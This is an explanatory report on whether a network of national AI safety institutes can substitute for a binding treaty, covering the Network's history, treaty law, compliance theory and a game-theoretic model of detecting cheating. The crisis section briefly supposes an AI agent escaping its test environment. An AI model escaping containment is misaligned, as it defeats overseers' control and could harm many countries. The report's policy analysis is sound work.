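# Networks of AI safety institutes as substitutes for binding international agreements

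## What the Network is and what a treaty would add

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They compare methods for testing models, run some tests together and publish guidance, but the Network places no legal obligations on them. Governments that want binding commitments from one another usually write a treaty, which can take many years to negotiate. The Network already exists, so it matters how much a group like this can do in place of a treaty.

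### From Bletchley to San Diego

The idea of an AI safety institute came from Britain. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there, including China's, signed a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States also announced its own institute in November, and Japan followed in February 2024.

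The plan for a network dates from the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which records a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement also lists possible steps, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents.

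Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the institutes met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya had joined. Germany and Italy, which had backed the Seoul statement, were not among the founders, and neither was China.

The Network kept its original name for a year. After the members met in San Diego in December 2025, the British government announced the present name, which drops the word "safety", in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain also became Network Coordinator, a role in which it helps shape the members' work on measurement. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which the British institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators,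 the outside organisations that test models, and covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out the best performance a model can give. The members next plan to agree on practices for testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### What the members promised each other

The founding document of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) is a mission statement of about a page that covers research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members plan to advance the science of AI risk and share the most relevant results. They plan to work towards common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint tests and sharing results from domestic evaluations. They also plan to develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and to engage countries at every level of development.

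Each of the four promises begins with "We plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member that shared nothing for a year would not have broken any promise, because it alone decides what is appropriate. The members also limited their efforts to what their national mandates allow.

The Network's members did not promise each other access to their models or to those of companies in their countries. They set up no way to check whether members keep their commitments, no procedure for warning each other of an accident, no secretariat and no budget. The leaders in Seoul had mentioned monitoring safety incidents, so the institutes took a step back when they left it out in San Francisco six months later.

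### Who the members are and what they can compel

The membership has not changed since the launch, but the members differ widely in age and funding. The early budgets below come partly from Araujo and colleagues and partly from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by CFG, a European think tank.

| Member | Body | Start | Early budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 | about £100 million |
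| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (first the US AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | unclear |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | €46.5 million |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (formerly the Digital Trust Centre) | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
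| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year (tentative) |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | January 2025 | unclear |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | no details of an institute at the launch | – | – |

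Legal power matters more than money here. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. In 2024 CFG counted one body in the group with such powers, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The Office can demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, evaluate the model and call for corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

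Britain's institute has the stronger reputation for testing but no comparable authority. It depends on pre-deployment access, in which developers let it test models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on developers' goodwill because it cannot legally compel them to share models, and that this access has come under threat. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the institute needs companies' models to do its job, so harsh criticism of a company could lose it access to the next one. If its researchers do find something dangerous, they cannot make the company delay the release or strengthen its safeguards.

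The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of mandatory incident reporting. The MPs also observed that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models.

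The Cabinet Office had already announced on 12 October, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government tabled an amendment a week later. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The bill would create this testing power only indirectly, since it would apply where a model's developer counts as a critical supplier to, say, an energy company. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government also committed to restricting international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland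 and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the Network but are not on that list.

The American institute shows how quickly a member can change course. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the centre a mission that still includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. But the centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an odd task for a member of a group whose work might one day support international rules. The centre changed its name again in October 2026, and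 NIST, its parent agency, keeps the clause about foreign regulation on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. None of this broke a commitment to the other members, because the United States had made no binding ones.

Other countries are still creating institutes, though not necessarily joining the Network. India has its own institute and is not a member. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, with the working name DE-AISI. As of September, Wählisch reports, four cities were competing to host it and the government had not settled its mandate. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wanted a research body focused narrowly on threats from the most advanced models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to also cover issues such as privacy and the use of AI in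 employment. Wählisch is concerned about which authority would have to act once the institute's staff found a serious threat.

### What makes an agreement a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A treaty can have any title, including convention, protocol, charter or exchange of notes. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, which judges infer from the wording and the circumstances. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, because the minutes recorded commitments that the two governments had accepted.

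The Network's mission statement would be hard to read as a binding agreement, because the heads of technical offices issued it and used "plan" and "intend" throughout. Lawyers call such a text soft law, a term for written international commitments that are not legally binding. Political scientists would call the Network itself a transgovernmental network, meaning regular cooperation between specialist agencies of different governments, without a treaty and often without their foreign ministries.

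First, a treaty would add legal obligation. A state that breaks a treaty must end the breach and make reparation to the other parties, who may suspend their own obligations if the breach is serious. The state also cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. This rule matters for AI because treaties bind states, while the models belong to companies. If the United States promised in a treaty to let foreign inspectors test new models but had no law requiring American developers to cooperate, it would have to pass one or be in breach. Under the mission statement, lacking the domestic power to act is a valid excuse.

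The next step is ratification, in which a state confirms its consent to a treaty its representatives have signed. In Britain the government normally lays the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either House can object. In the United States the Senate must approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority, although presidents also conclude binding agreements without going to the Senate. Ratification is slow, and some treaties fail at this stage. But a ratified treaty has the agreement of more of the political system, and leaving it usually takes formal notice. States can still leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020, a year after giving notice, and rejoined within months under a new president. The Network's members would get less warning than that if one of them stopped taking part.

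Many treaties also include a procedure for settling disputes, which may send them to arbitrators, the International Court of Justice or a body of the treaty's own. These arrangements depend on the states that run them. For example, the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The Network has no procedure for disputes, and its members currently have no obligations under it that they could dispute.

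A treaty can create inspection rights. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, lets each of its main parties appoint observers, who may enter any station on the continent at any time. The host cannot refuse them entry, whereas a developer can withdraw pre-deployment access.

Finally, a standing secretariat is a permanent staff that organises meetings, keeps records and chases late reports. Treaties and secretariats do not always go together. The Antarctic Treaty worked for more than forty years before its parties opened a secretariat in 2004. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has operated without a treaty since its founding in 1989, yet it has a secretariat and sends teams to assess its members' compliance. So the Network could acquire a permanent staff, and even some peer review, without a treaty. But that arrangement could not oblige governments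 to admit the reviewers or change their laws.

Alongside their report, the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when the country holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

### Three tasks and what success would look like

Whether the Network can substitute for a treaty depends on the job it would have to do. Three jobs come up repeatedly in the debate, and each has different requirements.

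The first is sharing evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Typically the testers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and score the results. Scores depend heavily on how long the model may work, which tools it has, how hard the testers try to get its best performance, and what counts as a pass, so two institutes can test the same model and get different scores. Sharing succeeds when a government that has not tested the model can rely on a partner's result. That government needs the result before release or soon after, enough of the method to judge it, and trust that the partner has not withheld bad findings. Withholding some information is sensible. In a paper that AISI, the British institute, summarises, its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive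 details, such as test data on chemical or biological hazards.

Verification means checking that a commitment is being kept, using methods the checked party does not control. Suppose several governments agreed that no developer in their countries would train a model above a certain size without agreed safeguards. Evaluators could test how a model behaves once they were given it, but they could not tell from the test whether it was the right model or whether the developer was training a second one in another data centre. Verification succeeds if it would probably expose a cheating government in time for the others to respond. It must also let an honest government prove its compliance without revealing state or company secrets.

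The third task is crisis coordination, which begins once something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment or criminals using a model to attack hospitals in several countries. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than governments are built to handle. At a minimum, governments would need an incident channel, an agreed line of contact for warning each other. To succeed, a warning must reach someone with authority in the other capitals within hours, and that person must understand it and be able to act on it, for example by getting a model taken offline. Governments would also need to send warnings even when doing so embarrasses them, and to agree beforehand on what is serious enough to report.

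## What theories of international cooperation predict

Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about when governments need a treaty to cooperate and when a looser arrangement is enough. Most of their examples come from trade, weapons, banking and pollution. The arguments also apply to AI because they depend much more on what a government gains by going its own way than on the subject matter.

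In a coordination problem, everyone gains by doing the same thing and nobody gains by departing from it. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, no driver had any reason to stay on the left. A cooperation problem is harder because everyone gains from joint restraint, but each gains more by cheating. Two countries that share a fishery both do better if both limit their catch, yet either can land more fish this year by ignoring the limit.

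*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law-journal essay, sorts AI issues in this way and argues for regimes that each deal with one problem, with autonomous weapons as the main example. The same sorting is useful for analyzing the Network, since sharing evaluations, verifying commitments and handling a crisis each involve some coordination and some temptation to cheat.

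### How much a treaty binds

"Binding" can mean several things. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), grades agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind states. Precision is how clearly the rules define what states must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to someone else, such as a court, to interpret the rules, settle disputes or make new rules. An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another.

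The Network's mission statement ranks near the bottom on obligation, precision and delegation. The guidance for evaluators that the members completed in July 2026 is more precise, but it adds no obligation and no outside body interprets it. The Financial Action Task Force also has no treaty, but it would score higher than the Network on precision and delegation.

Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, doubted that legal obligation has much effect by itself. Courts enforce contracts within a country, but no comparable court enforces most promises between states, so Lipson called "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole". A treaty survives only while each party believes it gains more by keeping the agreement than by ending it.

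On this view, a treaty mainly increases the harm to a government's reputation if it breaks its word, because its most senior officials have made a specific promise in public. Informal agreements put less reputation at risk because fewer people are watching or because senior officials are less involved. Both are true of the Network, whose founding text came from the heads of technical offices and interests mostly other specialists.

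A government that stakes its reputation on a treaty may still break it. Lipson argues that this depends on how much the government gains immediately by breaking the agreement, how much it values the future benefits it would lose, and how much its reputation would suffer. Its reputation does not suffer if nobody detects the violation, and vague terms give it an excuse. Some governments also have little reputation to protect. Lipson's example is indebted countries, which care least about their reputation when they do not expect to borrow again.

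Agreements of every kind are weakest when governments focus on the short term, which is a worry for AI. A government that believed the next two years would decide who leads the technology for a generation would care very little about being a trusted partner in ten years.

### Why governments choose informality anyway

Lipson argues that governments make many informal promises, even if these are weaker than treaties, because such promises avoid ratification, can be quick and quiet, and are easy to change or abandon. They are also less likely to deceive anyone, because nobody expects as much from them as from a treaty.

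Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, studied bodies such as the G7 and G20, in which governments meet regularly without a treaty or an independent secretariat. They found that states choose such bodies when they want flexibility, speed, little bureaucracy, protection for their sovereignty, control over information, or a way to manage uncertainty in a crisis. Several of these reasons fit AI testing, because the institutes handle security-sensitive results and the models they test change within months.

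Vabulas and Snidal's account fits the Network imperfectly because it concentrates on bodies that bring whole states together and leaves out cooperation between government agencies. The Network is as informal as the G20, but its members are mostly specialist offices, so it lacks the political power that the G20 has through presidents and finance ministers.

An informal body can replace a treaty or help prepare one. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, a 2011 draft by Vabulas and Snidal, suggests that informal bodies work alongside formal organisations when governments are unsure what others want or how events will unfold. Governments can then agree on a solution at low risk and leave a formal body to carry it out. Informal bodies replace formal organisations when governments want speed, ambiguity or weak enforcement. Weak enforcement makes sense for a government that expects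 to need a way out, though it is an odd choice if the purpose is to stop cheating.

The draft's best example of an informal group becoming a formal one is English football. Clubs in London agreed on common rules by 1863, but the London and Sheffield associations kept arguing about them, so the game needed a standing body to manage the rules. Vabulas and Snidal do not think informal groups must develop this way. Some work better if nobody tries to formalise them, and some members may support an informal group because it keeps a stronger one from forming.

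Precise and binding rules can also make an agreement harder to reach. Goldstein and Martin (2000), in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, argue that such rules in trade give domestic interest groups better information about what is at stake, which changes how they mobilise. Each developer would likewise know what it stood to lose from an AI treaty with exact limits. A vague plan to share best practices gives lobbyists much less information to act on.

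*Soft Pooling* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2024) points out that informal bodies can make collective decisions without creating legal obligations or handing authority to an international organisation. The Network made such a decision when it agreed on its guidance. What happens when a member dislikes a decision is a harder question.

### Specialists who work together directly

The most optimistic theory of networks focuses on specialists within governments. Slaughter (1997) argued in *The Real New World Order* that the state was separating into its courts, regulators, ministries and legislatures rather than disappearing, and that each of these was building links with its counterparts abroad. Police investigating an international fraud, for example, may get more help from a foreign police force than from an ambassador.

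Slaughter (2004) developed this idea in *A New World Order*, arguing that such networks keep order in three ways. They help national rules converge, because officials copy what works elsewhere. They improve compliance with existing agreements by strengthening the agencies that apply them. They also make cooperation easier, because officials who know one another can deal with practical problems as they come up. One chapter opens with Joel Klein, formerly the top American antitrust official, praising an international workshop where frontline enforcers could meet and work on such problems.

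According to Slaughter, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued that networks can lead to formal agreements, because countries whose rules have already converged have less to negotiate. His view falls between the idea that networks replace treaties and the idea that they merely supplement them. For the Network, this would mean common tests first and a treaty that refers to them later.

Officials can also move faster than diplomats. The book chapter *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (2021) describes how specialist departments bypass foreign ministries and deal with each other directly. Its case study is the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal scheme for intercepting weapons shipments. The Network has the same advantage, since engineers in Singapore and London can compare test results without waiting for their governments to agree on a text.

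Government networks are common in some fields and scarce in others, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) tried to explain why in *Varieties of Cooperation*. In security, where one would expect formal alliances and treaties, governments turn to networks when they worry about sovereignty or are uncertain about future conditions. Both concerns apply to advanced AI. A network may therefore be the most that governments can agree on, but it may not do everything they need.

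Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, made the best-known objection to Slaughter's optimism. He argued that networks of regulators can solve fairly simple coordination problems but struggle when a common standard helps some countries at the expense of others or when members have a reason to cheat. They also lack the means to monitor or enforce their own rules.

Verdier's 2009 summary of the article for the law blog Opinio Juris traces the trouble to the regulators' position at home. They answer to their own governments, courts and voters, and industries lobby them, so they cannot simply pursue the best outcome for the world. They also have little to bargain with. A trade minister might accept a poor deal on steel in return for a good one on farm goods, but a banking regulator who dislikes a banking rule usually cannot ask for concessions outside banking.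 The members then tend to water down the rule or accept the version that the most powerful countries prefer. Once they adopt it, banks or other firms push their own regulators to apply it loosely.

His three cases, in banking, securities and antitrust, fit the argument fairly well. Regulators in developed markets cooperated against securities fraud and reduced delays in international merger reviews. They had a much harder time with offshore financial centres, some of which attract business because their rules are lax. Verdier (2013) later added that financial standards had developed unevenly, with detailed rules on bank capital and very little progress on insurance, hedge funds or credit rating agencies.

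*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), published on the same blog, defends networks and makes a fair objection to the comparison. States ignore treaties too, so the proper test is whether networks fail more often than the alternatives, and large formal bodies such as the United Nations have also suffered paralysis. The response also argues that coordination is not second-rate, since both sides of any contract expect to benefit, and that a firm with only one product can still make good deals.

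That reply is strongest where the parties want the same thing, and it answers Verdier less well where they do not. Its author also conceded that during the 2008 financial crisis the established networks of regulators were nearly silent, and the G20, made up of political leaders, did most of the coordinating. So the regulators had spent years building relationships but still lacked the authority to act in the crisis.

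### Whether compliance needs enforcement

A treaty may not solve Verdier's problem either, if governments break treaties whenever it suits them. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) called this picture misleading and assumed instead that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They acknowledged that this was an assumption, since nobody could count all the occasions on which states respect or violate their obligations. Iraq, for instance, invaded Iran and Kuwait but consistently respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that record.

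They gave practical reasons for the assumption. Governments have limited time, so officials do not keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty. They follow the rule, and a colleague who wants to break it openly must do a lot of persuading. Governments also help write the treaties they sign, so the text already reflects their interests. Before the negotiations that led to the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the American position and nine other parts of the government formally cleared it.

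Chayes and Chayes argued that when states fail to comply with a treaty, they often have not deliberately chosen to cheat. The treaty may be unclear, the state may lack the money or skill to comply, or social and economic conditions may have changed. They therefore recommended settling disputes about what the treaty means, providing technical help and making everyone's conduct more visible. They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Scholars call this approach the managerial school.

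The Network could do some of this managerial work, such as helping Kenya build expertise or clearing up disagreements about how to read a test result. But the argument about official routine holds only if there is a rule to follow. If a member alone decides what information is "appropriate" to share, its officials can withhold nearly anything without having to persuade a colleague to break a rule.

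Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but argued that this was often because agreements required states to change little. They imagined a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. Because both orchestras make few mistakes, she concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, without noticing that her own orchestra has switched to easier music.

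Governments choose which treaties to join, so a record of full compliance may only show that they promised little. Compliance doesn't measure what Downs and colleagues call depth, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes had themselves noted that members of the International Whaling Convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

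Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Each prefers lower tariffs on both sides but would do better still if only the other side cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two rounds of punishment. Larger cuts need the threat of longer punishment, and even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of no more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a deeper agreement needs a stronger response to cheating.

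Arms control gives some support to the argument by Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation requires enforcement. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second agreement allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Later treaties made real cuts with little enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Downs and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist, but suggest that these cuts looked deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time.

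The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, fits the view that ambitious agreements need enforcement. It was ambitious, and several parties cheated. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and responded weakly to those it knew about or suspected. Confusion and a shortage of technical help probably don't explain the extra tonnage.

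Oil tanker regulation is the most useful example in the dispute between managerial and enforcement theories of compliance, because both sides cite it as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerial scholars attribute this to easier monitoring, since an inspector in port can see a tank far more easily than a spill in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both were probably necessary, because inspectors had to detect a violation before anyone could penalize it, and inspections without penalties would have deterred few operators.

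Downs and colleagues cannot determine how often governments face a real temptation to cheat, and they admit that their argument loses most of its force if such temptation is rare. They also grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The Network could therefore encourage cooperation without having power over anyone. If its tests convinced governments that a certain kind of model was dangerous to its owner as well as to everyone else, restraint would become more attractive and cheating less so.

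### A worked example

A simple game shows why hidden cheating is damaging. Suppose governments A and B have agreed to hold back from a risky kind of AI training. In every round, each decides whether to hold back or cheat. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a cooperation problem. If A and B play it only once, both cheat. A gets 5 instead of 3 by cheating when B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by cheating when B also cheats. B faces the same choice, so they end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back.

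Two governments that would cheat in a single round can cooperate if the interaction repeats. Suppose each cooperates until it sees the other cheat, and then cheats in every later round. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A government with a *d* of 0.95 cares nearly as much about the next round as about this one, while a government with a *d* of 0.2 cares much less about the next round.

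Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Any government that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep the agreement without a court to enforce it.

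This assumes that B discovers the cheating after one round. If it takes *k* rounds, A collects 5 in each of them before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5, and the required patience rises quickly:

| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | Lowest *d* that keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The government must value payoffs that arrive after discovery at least half as much as payoffs today. If discovery takes a year, it must care at least half as much about next year as about this year. If discovery takes three years, it must care that much about the fourth year, which is difficult for a government facing an election.

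Random checks work in a similar way. If an inspection catches a cheater with probability *q* in each round, the agreement holds when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). A one-in-four chance of detection requires a *d* of at least 0.8, and a one-in-ten chance requires about 0.91. Inspectors can therefore miss most cheating in any given round and still deter a patient government.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when cheating has a larger payoff. If that payoff were 10 instead of 5, perhaps because the cheater expected a lasting military lead, *d* would have to be at least 0.78 with discovery after one round and 0.94 with discovery after four. This is another effect of depth, since the more a government gives up by holding back, the more it gains by secretly carrying on.

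These conditions are the same whether or not the agreement is a treaty. A treaty helps only by changing the numbers, and it might do so by making cheating more damaging to a country's reputation. If that damage cut the payoff for cheating from 5 to 4, the lowest *d* that sustains cooperation when cheating is discovered after one round would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. But cheating damages a country's reputation only once it is discovered, so a treaty without inspections helps least where cheating is easiest to hide.

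Inspection rights would do more than legal force alone, because they would shorten the time it takes to discover cheating. Dai, who studied how treaty bodies gather information, contrasts the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which includes routine and special inspections, with most human rights treaties, which are also legally binding but have nothing comparable. The other government must also be prepared to respond. If it would keep restraining itself no matter what it discovered, its partner would do better to cheat, however patient that partner was.

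Choosing a common test format is a different game. Suppose A and B can each test models in format X or format Y. A's engineers already use X and B's already use Y, but the two sides can compare results only if both use the same format.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both governments use X, B gets 2 by staying and 0 by switching alone, so it stays. The same is true if both settle on Y. This holds even if *d* is zero, meaning that neither government cares about the future. They need no inspectors or punishment, and an email may be enough for them to agree on which option to use.

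Institutes may still disagree over which format to choose, because each prefers its own. Verdier describes this distributive problem. The better-equipped institute will probably get its way. Disagreement over formats is a much smaller problem than cheating, since even the institute that gives way would rather use the other's format than have no common one.

### Predictions for the three tasks

The Network should do well at sharing evaluation methods. Its members should agree on formats, run joint tests and keep using the results without any legal duty to do so, with the best-equipped institutes setting most of the terms. If members are still running incompatible tests years from now, or drop out of joint exercises that require few resources, the case for networks is weaker than even Verdier argues.

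Sharing test results is riskier for an institute than agreeing on a format, because an institute that passes on a damaging finding about a company in its own country may hurt that company, annoy its government or lose access to the next model. The theories therefore predict that members will share less as the information becomes more valuable, and least of all about unreleased models. If members regularly and promptly shared bad news about companies in their own countries without a legal duty to do so, that would count against this prediction.

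**Verifying compliance.** These theories predict that the Network will be unable to verify a costly commitment if a member resists. It has no inspection rights, its members have limited powers at home, and the gain from secret training could be large. Any commitments it adopts would probably be shallow ones that governments and developers would have followed anyway, and a member that found them inconvenient could probably stop complying without much penalty.

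To disprove this prediction, a member would have to accept a limit that required a real sacrifice, let others verify its compliance by means it did not control, and keep to the limit once breaking it became attractive, all without a treaty. Good detection technology could make that possible, because in the game-theoretic model, early detection of violations helps sustain cooperation whether or not an agreement is legally binding. If states broke a binding AI treaty as readily as voluntary commitments, that would suggest that the lack of binding law was not the obstacle to cooperation.

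The theories disagree about coordination in a crisis. Informal bodies are fast and suit uncertain conditions, and once an accident threatens everyone, governments have good reason to share what they know. Agreeing on a line of contact is mostly a coordination problem. Downs and colleagues, who are usually skeptical, call the agreement that set up the Soviet-American hotline in 1963 valuable even though it limited no weapons.

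The first warning of an accident is hard to get from the institutes. A government whose own company caused the accident may want to say nothing until it has fixed the problem, and the head of a testing institute usually cannot order a model offline. The silence of the financial networks in 2008 also suggests this difficulty. The best guess is that specialists will help explain an incident, while leaders, ministers or security agencies send the important warnings and decide what to do, probably through channels outside the Network. This prediction would be wrong if the institutes themselves warned one another within hours, including about embarrassing failures at home, and governments acted on those warnings.

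## Measured effects of binding and non-binding agreements

Researchers have tested these predictions mainly with data on currency rules, banking, money laundering, pollution and public health. Chachko (2024) reviews how scholars of international law moved from theory to statistical work on narrow policy questions. A recurring difficulty in this work, which Downs and colleagues raised, is that governments may join only the agreements they would have followed anyway.

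### The pooled evidence on treaties

The broadest analysis of treaties' effects is a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured these effects and found 224, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Only 82 gave their results in enough detail to combine. Those 82 covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

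Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few seemed to do harm. For example, the pooled studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

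The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion, that a court, committee or other authority could impose. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

The result on transparency weakens the case for the Network, which offers little else. One likely reason for the result is that many treaties ask for reports but impose no consequences for bad ones.

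Other patterns in the data are more favorable to the Network. Treaties negotiated in small groups were more effective than those with hundreds of signatories, and effects were larger around the time of signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the legal force that comes later. If so, officials who meet regularly without a treaty could get some of the same benefit.

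The pooled figures indicate how reliably the studies point in one direction, but not how much governments changed. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic grows with sample size as well as effect size.

The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included plans to compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms before the results were known. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from searching the results afterwards, but it doesn't prove that enforcement caused the better results. Governments that expect to be penalised may stay out of agreements with penalties. Spilker (2012) raised this problem for trade agreements that can withhold economic benefits from countries that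 abuse human rights.

### Do treaties change states or select them?

Simmons and von Stein debated this selection problem in 2005, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports. Simmons had found in 2000 that those that accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after accounting for measured differences between countries.

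*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, and compares the problem of measuring a treaty's effect to a badly run drug trial. If patients choose for themselves whether to take a drug, the sick will take it and the healthy will not, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what the drug did. With treaties the bias tends to run the other way, because the "healthy" countries sign.

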